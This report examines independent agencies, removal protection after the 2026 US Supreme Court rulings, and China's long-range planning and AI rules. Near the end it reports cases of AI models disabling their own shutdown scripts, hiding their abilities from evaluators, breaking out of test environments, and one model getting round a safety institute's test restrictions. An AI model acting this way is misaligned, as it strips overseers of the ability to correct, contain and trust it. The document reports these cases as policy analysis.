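Sunak's decision may still have been right, but he announced it at a party conference, with an election due within 16 months, and no independent body first had to judge whether the new evidence justified it. The Dutch programme can change course regularly, because the commissioner reviews the whole strategy every six years and the cabinet has to answer in public. The review completed in 2026 concluded that carrying on as before was not an option.

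## Independent agencies and the power to dismiss their heads

The Delta Commissioner and Britain's Climate Change Committee can only advise ministers, who can reject their recommendations. Most rich democracies have gone further with interest rates, letting an independent central bank set them. An independent agency is a public body that decides or advises without taking day-to-day orders from ministers or a president. Many have removal protection, a legal rule that lets a president or minister dismiss the agency's head only for stated causes.

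American regulators of competition, nuclear power and consumer products had this protection too. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck it down for one of them, in a ruling that seems to cover nearly all the others. The same day, it upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. A president could therefore probably fire the head of any new federal AI regulator at will. How much that matters depends on what removal protection achieved.

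### Why a government would give power away

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example of time inconsistency is inflation. Robert Barro and David Gordon gave it a simple form in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Inflation that nobody expected lifts the economy for a while, because wages are already fixed and firms hire more when their prices rise. Inflation that everybody expected gives no such lift and still does harm. If *p* is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expect, the government wants to keep this loss as small as possible:

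loss = (*a*/2)*p*² − *b*(*p* − *e*)

Here *a* measures how much the government minds inflation, and *b* how much it gains from a surprise. People settle their wages first, so the government takes expected inflation, *e*, as given. An extra point of inflation does about *ap* of harm and brings a gain of *b*, so the government raises inflation until *p* = *b*/*a*. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect *b*/*a*. Inflation then surprises no one, and the country has the inflation without the gain.

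With *b* = 4 and *a* = 1, inflation is 4% and the loss is 8. If people believed a promise of zero inflation and the government kept it, the loss would be 0. But once people believed the promise, the government could do better by breaking it. Inflation of 4% would then add 8 to the loss and subtract 16, for a total of −8, which is a net gain. People don't believe the promise because the government has this incentive to break it.

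Now suppose the government hands the decision to a central banker who gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does. With *a* = 4, the banker chooses 1% inflation, and people expect 1%. The loss, still measured with the government's *a* = 1, falls from 8 to 0.5.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed this solution in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) and also identified its drawback, lost flexibility. A central banker who hates inflation will do too little when the economy needs help. For example, suppose that in the same model *b* is 2 in a normal year and 6 in a recession. The two are equally likely, and people must settle their wages before they know which is coming.

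| How much the banker minds inflation (*a*) | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation in a recession | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the government) | 2% | 6% | 6.00 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.5% | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.2% | −0.40 |
| Without limit | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

A banker who never tolerates inflation is far better than the government, but slightly worse than one who allows a little in a recession. The best choice in this example is *a* = 5. Rogoff's model uses a different kind of shock but also implies that society should pick someone stricter than itself, though not completely inflexible.

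Bennett McCallum pointed out a flaw in this arrangement in 1995. In the simple case, where *b* is always 4, the banker has *a* = 4 and people expect 1% inflation, a government that sacked the banker and chose 4% would have a loss of −4 instead of 0.5, a gain of 4.5. If there is no penalty for dismissing the banker, people will expect it, and inflation goes back to 4%. Delegation has then only moved the time inconsistency from setting the interest rate to deciding whether to keep the banker. Delegation works if firing the banker would add more than 4.5 to the government's loss, whether through court cases, panicking investors or lost votes. Susanne Lohmann argued in 1992 that this penalty should be high but not infinite, so that a government can still step in during an emergency.

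### Did independent central banks lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment didn't vary consistently with independence, so the study gives little evidence of the trade-off Rogoff described.

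But the same countries might have had low inflation anyway. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and lobby for both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the law is a result of their influence rather than the cause of low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they allowed for factors such as a country's debt and its openness to trade.

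Sudden changes in the law are more informative than comparisons between countries. When Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, the long-run inflation implied by bond prices fell at once. Britain's tolerance for inflation can't have changed in a day, so investors evidently thought the reform mattered, although they may also have learned something about the new government from the announcement.

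Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992) that legal independence went with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed predicted inflation. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, using data on 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, later found that legal independence went with lower inflation there too. In Turkey, for example, dismissals were frequent. President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation was about 16% when he removed the third and passed 85% in October 2022, though a worldwide surge in energy prices contributed to the rise.

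Politicians can also pressure a central bank governor without dismissing them. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder searched country reports on 118 central banks and found that about one in ten was under reported pressure at a typical point in the 2010s. The pressure was nearly always for looser monetary policy, and inflation tended to be higher where banks were pressured. Legal independence did not reliably prevent such pressure.

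Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses archival records to count presidents' personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. It identifies political pressure from the case of Richard Nixon, who pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, eventually raises the price level by about 7 or 8%, with no lasting gain in output. The estimate relies heavily on one episode. Still, Burns was protected from removal throughout, and that protection evidently doesn't ensure that a central bank's head will resist pressure.

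### Which agencies survive

Central banks are unusual because bond markets react within minutes if a government interferes with them. Most agencies lack this protection, and political turnover puts them at risk. In his study of American agencies, Lewis estimated that an agency created while one party controlled both the White House and Congress was about 20% less likely to survive ten years if the other party later controlled both. War also raised the risk, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

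That study left open whether protecting an agency from the president helps it last. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examined this using data on agencies from the same years. Agencies with protections such as fixed terms for their leaders, limits on how many leaders may come from one party, and exemption from the White House's budget review lasted significantly longer than others.

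His explanation has more to do with Congress than with presidents. Congress insulates an agency when it expects to disagree with the White House. The agency then produces policies closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish it. In 1938 Harry Truman, then a senator, wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways because he thought a cabinet department would be too open to political interference. Congress still abolished the commission in 1995.

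The finding doesn't prove that insulation caused agencies to last longer, because Congress may insulate the agencies it values most. Lewis also raises a puzzle about the strategy, since the election an agency's founders fear could also produce a majority to repeal its protections. Repeal is hard in the United States, where a new law must get past many veto players, but much easier in two-party parliamentary systems. He cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell's argument that politicians in those systems do better to spread a policy's benefits widely and organise the people who receive them.

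### Three bodies for people not yet born

Few groups are harder to organise than future generations, and three parliamentary systems have tried giving them an official of their own.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. He could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in a dozen fields. Committees had to give him time to prepare his opinion, so he could delay bills the government wanted passed quickly. His main sponsor was Tommy Lapid, leader of the secular party Shinui. Members of the Knesset came to resent the cost and the interference. Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the year Shinui lost all its seats, and the Knesset never replaced him. It repealed the law in 2010.

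The Hungarian environmental group Védegylet spent years campaigning for an ombudsman for future generations. Parliament created the post in 2007 and the next year elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer. Fülöp could investigate complaints, obtain documents, go to court and call on polluters to stop. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution. From 2012 a single commissioner replaced the separate ombudsmen, and the one for future generations became a deputy with much weaker powers. This is a fairly clear case of hollowing out, because the new constitution mentions future generations several times even though the office meant to protect them was weakened.

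The Welsh version has lasted longest. A 2015 Act requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner with a seven-year term. The commissioner can review what those bodies do and make recommendations, to which they must publish a reply, but can't block anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to tell how much she influenced the decision.

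The Welsh commissioner's survival may owe as much to political support as to the post's weakness. Israel's commissioner could delay laws and Hungary's could take opponents to court, while the Welsh one can only embarrass people. But Labour, which created the Welsh post, also led every Welsh government in the post's first ten years. The other two commissioners lost their protectors within a few years, and no organised group was strong enough to replace them.

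### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The American case for removal protection began with William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey in 1933 without alleging any of these, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey soon died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members did not exercise the president's own power. Congress relied on this ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, for the next 90 years when it set up agencies run by several commissioners with fixed terms.

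In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts starts from the Constitution's first words about the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. He argues that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and can answer to voters for what they do only if he can remove them. Roberts cites a 1789 debate in which the first Congress accepted that presidents could dismiss department heads, and a 1926 case about a fired postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts counts all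 of this as executive power, even if a court calls it "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial".

He also denies that independent agencies were ever free of politics. He argues that shielding them from the president mostly made them more dependent on Congress. Lewis's 2004 study, which the opinion does not cite, supports this argument.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two liberals, replies that the Constitution never mentions a general power of removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents built the modern government on the old rule. She accepts that accountability matters but thinks continuity and impartiality do too, and that elected politicians should strike the balance. She adds that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A rule that reserves seats for the opposition party does nothing if the president can fire whoever sits in them, as happened at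 the FTC. Her list of agencies likely to lose their independence includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies sweeping powers partly because it thought presidents would not control them, and now presidents do. He calls the problem a ratchet, because the president could veto a law taking the powers back, and Congress may now need two-thirds of both chambers to recover what it granted by a simple majority.

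The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The court left open whether Congress can still protect judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court from dismissal, and it did not address lower-ranking officials.

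The old protection achieved less than its name suggests, since Sotomayor herself observes that the FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, never had removal protection in their statute, and Gorsuch notes that this had generally not prevented them from being independent. Custom seems to have provided part of the protection. Under the new rule, a president who wants strict safety enforcement can replace a lax commissioner on the first day. But the agency's policy becomes less durable, because each election can reverse it at once instead of over several years.

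### Why the central bank was different

The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose 14-year term runs to 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her of mortgage fraud committed before she took office. Trump demanded on social media that she resign immediately, and fired her within days. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. Cook called the allegation a pretext. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook but expands* reported no sign that a criminal investigation was moving forward.

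In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Court ruled on procedural grounds that a governor with a fixed term is entitled to hear the evidence and answer it before the president decides, and that a social media post doesn't meet that standard.

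Roberts went further than he needed to, writing that judges may review whether the president had cause and that the bar for cause is substantial. Whether alleged misconduct meets it depends on how serious the misconduct is and whether it bears on the governor's work. Otherwise any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, and a governor would keep that risk in mind when voting on interest rates. McCallum's objection to delegation is similar, since a president who can easily fire a governor may be able to influence the governor's votes without doing so.

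In the opinion, Roberts even describes a case of time inconsistency. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Congress concluded, Roberts writes, that it would have to "tie its own hands" and let a partly private bank issue money instead. The founders gave the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, similar independence. Roberts treats the Fed as that bank's descendant and therefore as an exception to *Slaughter*.

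The four dissenters had different complaints:

- Clarence Thomas thought that the law required only some cause, which the fraud allegation supplied, and that the protection was unconstitutional anyway.
- Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the court had settled difficult questions in an emergency application, before lower courts had established the facts.
- Amy Coney Barrett saw a serious tension with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), and thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the case. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes her further objection that the order blocks Cook's removal even if the president now meets the court's requirements.

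Sotomayor, who voted with Roberts on Cook, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only monetary policy deserves such treatment. The economic argument for independence applies wherever a government will be tempted to abandon a good plan, which seems to include nuclear regulation as much as monetary policy. But the court's exception rests on history, and regulators of reactors or AI models have no eighteenth-century precedent. A new regulator therefore can't get protection by showing that the economic argument applies to it too.

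The Fed is not safe either. The court did not decide whether Trump can eventually remove Cook, and Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) reported that he vowed on the day of the ruling to try again. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* argues that the decision only partly insulates the bank, which remains exposed to presidential threats and demands.

### What a new American regulator could still have

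After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly can't protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal if the regulator writes binding rules, punishes companies or takes them to court. Congress can still use other tools, but each protects against something narrower.

Congress could put the important rules in the statute itself, such as a ban on releasing a model without an outside safety test, because a president can't repeal a law. But somebody has to enforce the ban, and courts seldom review an agency's decision not to act against a particular company. The Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter* that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue violators. A judge can, however, order an agency to act when the law sets a specific duty with a deadline, such as publishing a standard by a certain date. Congress could also let people harmed by a model sue the company without waiting for the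 regulator, but federal courts usually require an actual or imminent injury, which is hard to show before a disaster.

The public procedure for repealing a rule would still slow a hostile president. The Congressional Research Service suggests adding quorum rules, so that a commission can't act with too few members, or requiring a supermajority, so that the president's party needs at least one vote from the other party.

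Whether such voting rules help depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. Suppose the law lets companies release a model unless the commission objects. A president can then stop all objections by firing enough members to break the quorum, so the quorum rule makes sabotage easier. If the law instead forbids release until the commission approves, the same firings stop every release, and companies will demand new commissioners. The replacements may be compliant, but the Senate has to confirm them. Requiring approval is far more burdensome for industry, and a commission that is slow or short of staff would delay harmless products too.

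Agencies can also still have independent funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. This funding protects an agency from Congress but not from its own head, and it didn't prevent the 2025 halt to the bureau's work.

A body without enforcement powers has better legal prospects. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he distinguished investigating and informing from executing the law. An adviser attached to Congress, similar to Britain's Climate Change Committee and limited to testing models and publishing the results, might therefore remain independent of the president. But it would depend on Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until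 1995, when a new Republican majority closed it.

States have the most freedom to protect agency heads from dismissal, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal presidency and each state decides who can dismiss its own officials. California divides the five seats on its privacy agency's board among the governor, the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers. Each can remove only their own appointees, so no single politician can dismiss the whole board. A state regulator has no power over a model's release elsewhere, but a company that wants Californian customers has to obey Californian law unless Congress overrides it with a federal one.

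## China's long-range plans and its AI rules

No Chinese official has the legal protection that kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. The Communist Party chooses the heads of ministries, regulators, courts and the central bank and can dismiss any of them. It has governed since 1949 without having to win a competitive national election. If elections and changes of party were the main reason promises fail, China should keep its promises unusually well, even though autocracies on average don't. China's record is mixed, since it built the world's largest high-speed rail network in under twenty years but took about seventy years to raise the retirement age.

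### How a plan reaches a county office

China has published five-year plans since 1953, and the current one covers 2026 to 2030. The plans shape budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

Since 2006 the plans have separated binding targets, which officials must meet, from "expected" ones, which are closer to forecasts. The central government splits a binding target among the provinces, which split their shares among cities and then counties. The 2006 plan called for a 20% cut in energy use per unit of output by 2010. Hainan, an island with little industry, got a target of 12%, while industrial Shandong got 22%. Local leaders sign contracts accepting their targets, and their superiors grade them. A few targets carry a "one-vote veto":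 officials who miss one cannot be promoted that year, however well they do on everything else.

Scholars disagree about how much good results help officials get promoted. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found that growth did not improve officials' chances in the party's top ranks, where connections to senior leaders mattered more. Both may be right, since later research suggests that performance matters more in the lower ranks than at the top.

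County and city leaders often change posts after three or four years. An official who is responsible for a thirty-year goal will have another job long before anyone knows whether it was met. So even without elections, the people who carry out Chinese policy have reason to prefer quick, visible results.

### Faked readings and sudden crackdowns

For years, local governments measured the air pollution on which their superiors judged them. The central government then connected monitoring stations directly to Beijing, city by city. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares pollution readings just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, jumped by 35% and stayed higher. The air can't have worsened that much overnight in hundreds of places, so the old figures were almost certainly too low.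 Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests residents hadn't known how bad the air was.

Automation made cheating harder but did not end it. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors, and a court later convicted them.

Beijing also sends inspection teams to the provinces. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the first round quickly reduced pollution, but had a lasting effect mainly on PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* (2019) found reductions in only three of six pollutants, and sulphur dioxide was not one of them. According to the 2019 study, the three that fell were those that mattered most in the central government's assessments.

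A deadline can prompt a late burst of effort. In 2010, as the energy target came due, several local governments that were behind cut off electricity to factories, and in some places to homes. China finished just short of its 20% goal, at 19.1%.

A regulator that graded AI developers on their own safety tests would give them the same temptation to cheat.

### Seventy years to raise the retirement age

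In the 1950s China set retirement at 60 for men, 55 for women in office jobs and 50 for women in manual jobs. Life expectancy has since risen from below 50 to about 79, and the working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, projected that the main urban pension fund would run out of reserves by 2035.

The party announced in 2013 that it would gradually raise the retirement age. Ministers then spent years promising a detailed plan, while the idea angered people online. Older workers wanted their pensions, young ones feared for their jobs, and many families relied on retired grandparents for childcare. The legislature passed the change in September 2024, within days of taking it up.

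Since January 2025, men's retirement age has been rising by one month for every four months later they were born, the same pace as in France's 2023 reform. By the end of 2039, the retirement age will be 63 for men and 55 or 58 for women, depending on their job. Workers who have paid in for long enough can retire up to three years early, but not before the old retirement age.

Although China's leaders could not be voted out, they delayed an unpopular reform for longer than most democracies did. Once they acted, they put it into force without the parliamentary crisis that Emmanuel Macron faced. The reform is still new, and its heaviest burden will come in the 2030s.

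### Fast railways and their debts

A 2004 Chinese plan called for 12,000 km of fast passenger railway by 2020. The government raised the target several times and beat it each time. The first line built for 350 km/h opened between Beijing and Tianjin in 2008. During roughly the same years that Britain debated its HS2 high-speed line, China's network kept growing, and it passed 50,000 km at the end of 2025.

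Railway building suits the Chinese system well because kilometres of track are easy to count, the state owns the land and the banks, and local leaders want a station while they are still in office. In 2011 a corruption scandal brought down the railway minister, and a crash that July killed 40 people, but neither stopped the programme for long.

China State Railway, the national operator, still owed about 6.2 trillion yuan (roughly $850 billion) at the end of 2024 and made a profit of less than 4 billion yuan that year. Zhao Jian, a transport economist in Beijing, has warned for years that many lines carry too few passengers to repay their loans. In 2021 the central government restricted the building of new lines alongside existing ones that had spare capacity.

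Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) question the whole approach in *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* They compared 95 large Chinese road and rail projects with 806 in rich democracies. The Chinese projects finished much closer to schedule, but three-quarters went over budget, and the average overrun across the Chinese sample was 31%. Of the Chinese projects with enough data, 55% brought benefits worth less than they cost. For example, if a road is expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 140, a 31% overrun raises the cost to 131, and traffic only 7% below forecast is then enough to bring the benefits below the cost.

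Defenders of the building programme reply that most of those projects were roads begun before the high-speed era, and that forecasts for single projects miss the gains from a connected network. A World Bank study, *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (2019), estimated a respectable economic return of about 8% a year on the lines open by 2015. But those were mostly the busiest routes, and later lines serve less populated provinces. Ansar and colleagues also predicted that infrastructure would cause a national financial crisis. Ten years later, that hasn't happened, although many local governments are struggling with debt. The evidence that China can finish its projects is good, and much stronger than the evidence that it chooses the right ones.

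### Thirty-five years of one child

The one-child policy is the clearest case of a Chinese commitment that lasted too long. The party introduced it nationally in 1980 in an open letter, where it suggested that a different policy might be possible in 30 years. The policy allowed exceptions, especially for rural couples whose first child was a girl. Officials enforced the limit with fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations.

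Most of the fall in births came before the one-child policy. Women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, after a milder campaign for later marriage and smaller families. By the early 1990s the average had dropped below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable, but the policy ran for another two decades. Demographers petitioned the leadership to relax it in 2004. Officials replied that the census had missed children whose parents hid them, which was partly true and hard to disprove.

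Parts of the government had an interest in keeping the policy. A large family-planning bureaucracy enforced it, local governments kept the fines (at least 20 billion yuan in 2012), and birth targets carried the one-vote veto. The government merged the family-planning commission into the health ministry in 2013, loosened the one-child rule later that year, and allowed all couples two children from 2016. The merger may have removed an obstacle to these changes, or the leaders may already have decided on them. Births still roughly halved between 2016 and 2024.

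China's lack of organised opposition allowed the mistake to continue. In a country with a free press and competitive elections, the victims and demographers would probably have forced a debate much sooner.

### Climate targets with room to spare

China has tended to promise what it already expects to achieve:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut carbon dioxide per unit of output by 40–45% from 2005 to 2020 | Cut of about 48% |
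| Install 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 | Reached in 2024 |
| Cut carbon dioxide per unit of output by 18% from 2020 to 2025 | Cut of only about 5% in the first three years |
| "Strictly control" new coal power from 2021 to 2025 | More than 200 gigawatts approved in 2022 and 2023 |
| Bring carbon dioxide emissions to a peak before 2030 | Roughly flat in 2024 and 2025 |

A country can also meet a target for emissions per unit of output while its total emissions rise. If the economy grows by 5% a year for five years, an 18% cut in emissions per unit of output still lets total emissions rise by almost 5%.

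The coal promise was the one that became hard to keep. Power shortages hit much of the country in autumn 2021, and a drought dried up hydroelectric dams the next summer. Local governments and power companies wanted coal plants as insurance, and the central government let them build. It didn't have to repeal the promise to "strictly control" coal, because the promise set no numerical limit.

In September 2025 Xi Jinping promised that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, the country's first target for an absolute cut across the whole economy. Many outside analysts had hoped for a cut closer to 30%. The target also leaves the peak undefined. A 10% cut would bring emissions down to 12.6 billion tonnes if they peak at 14 billion, but only to 13.5 billion if they peak at 15 billion. Still, a weak target that China beats may do the climate more good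 than a strong one that another country abandons. China also has solar panel, battery and electric car industries with a stake in cutting emissions.

### Rules on what chatbots may say

China's binding AI rules mostly concern information. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion or separatism. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. A company that offers the public a service that could sway opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm.

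A 2024 document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out the assessment's requirements. It lists 31 risks, starting with political ones. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the questions on a list it should answer.

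Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. These labels help against fraud and rumours.

Under these rules, the state checks models before developers release them to the public, which few governments do. But the interim measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a developer could train a dangerous system and use it internally without triggering them.

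The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for everything from runaway AI to a fake video of a party leader. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) describes the main tension in China as between control and speed, whereas Americans argue about safety and speed. A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fits that description. It lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using synthetic media to wage "public-opinion warfare". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that parts of what Beijing calls AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Passing every political test also does not ensure that a model will refuse to help someone build a weapon.

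### Catastrophic risk as guidance

The measures against catastrophe are newer and less binding. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 and has revised each September since. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the first version included the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version added a principle of "preventing loss of control".

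The third, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats some of this as a present concern. It describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of progress may escape human control. Its principles call for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks, but they also make promoting AI innovation the "first priority". A later passage lists other countries' export controls among the risks to safety.

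None of this is mandatory for companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the second version a useful guide to official thinking and a possible preview of technical standards, but "not a binding regulatory document". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence while holding off on new binding rules.

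Guidelines on AI agents, which act with little supervision, came out in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, they say developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, reports that TC260 has also proposed eight standards for agents, on topics including security testing and how agents work together.

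| | Content and social stability | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | 2023 generative AI measures, 2025 labelling rules | Governance Framework, 2026 agent guidelines |
| Legal force | Binding | Mostly guidance |
| Hurdle before release | Security assessment and registration | No specific test in the national rules |
| Cost of ignoring it | Fines or suspension of the service | Little, unless officials step in |

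Official opinion isn't united on how much the second column matters. One state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to AI Safety in China. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, a network launched in February 2025, has eminent leaders but limited resources, in the assessment of AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

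### The general law that keeps receding

In 2023 and 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its annual list of planned legislation. In 2025 it dropped the item, and the government kept adding narrower rules. Amendments to the national Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added its first clause on AI. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but creates no specific new duties for developers.

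Narrow rules have advantages when the technology changes every few months. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the new five-year plan explains the plan's idea of "trigger-based regulation", in which the government lets innovation proceed and steps in quickly when a concrete danger appears. This works for a harmful app that the CAC can pull within a day, but it is much less suited to a danger that arrives all at once.

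China may be reviving plans for a general AI law, though nobody has announced a date. In March 2026 the legislature promised only more research, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports. By May the State Council's agenda included faster work on comprehensive legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). An official of the national planning commission repeated the promise on 3 November, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

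China's plan for 2026 to 2030 devotes more space to AI safety than any earlier plan, with language on risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the only dangers it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. A separate initiative sets a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Local officials know how their superiors will grade them on adoption, but they have no equivalent target for preventing a disaster.

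In October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain these technologies, but not remote access over the internet. They matter for safety because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone run and alter a model, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech found it unclear whether talk of such controls came from worry about dangerous models or about leaking know-how.

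### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese firms signed a domestic pledge that includes testing models for dangers and setting up safety teams. Lee reports that DeepSeek tests its models for severe risks but doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it acts on them.

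Companies did more on safety in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the help Moonshot's Kimi gives with cyberattacks. But Concordia's monitoring of frontier models found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was not, and by August its measures of risk had risen severalfold. That month another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

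Lee argues that the record is modest because political content can end a company's business now, while a catastrophe is remote. A compliance department will therefore assign staff to political content before catastrophic risk.

### Talks with Washington

An agreement with the United States would give China an outside party that might object if it changed course. The two countries' official AI talks had been frozen for two years when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a new dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

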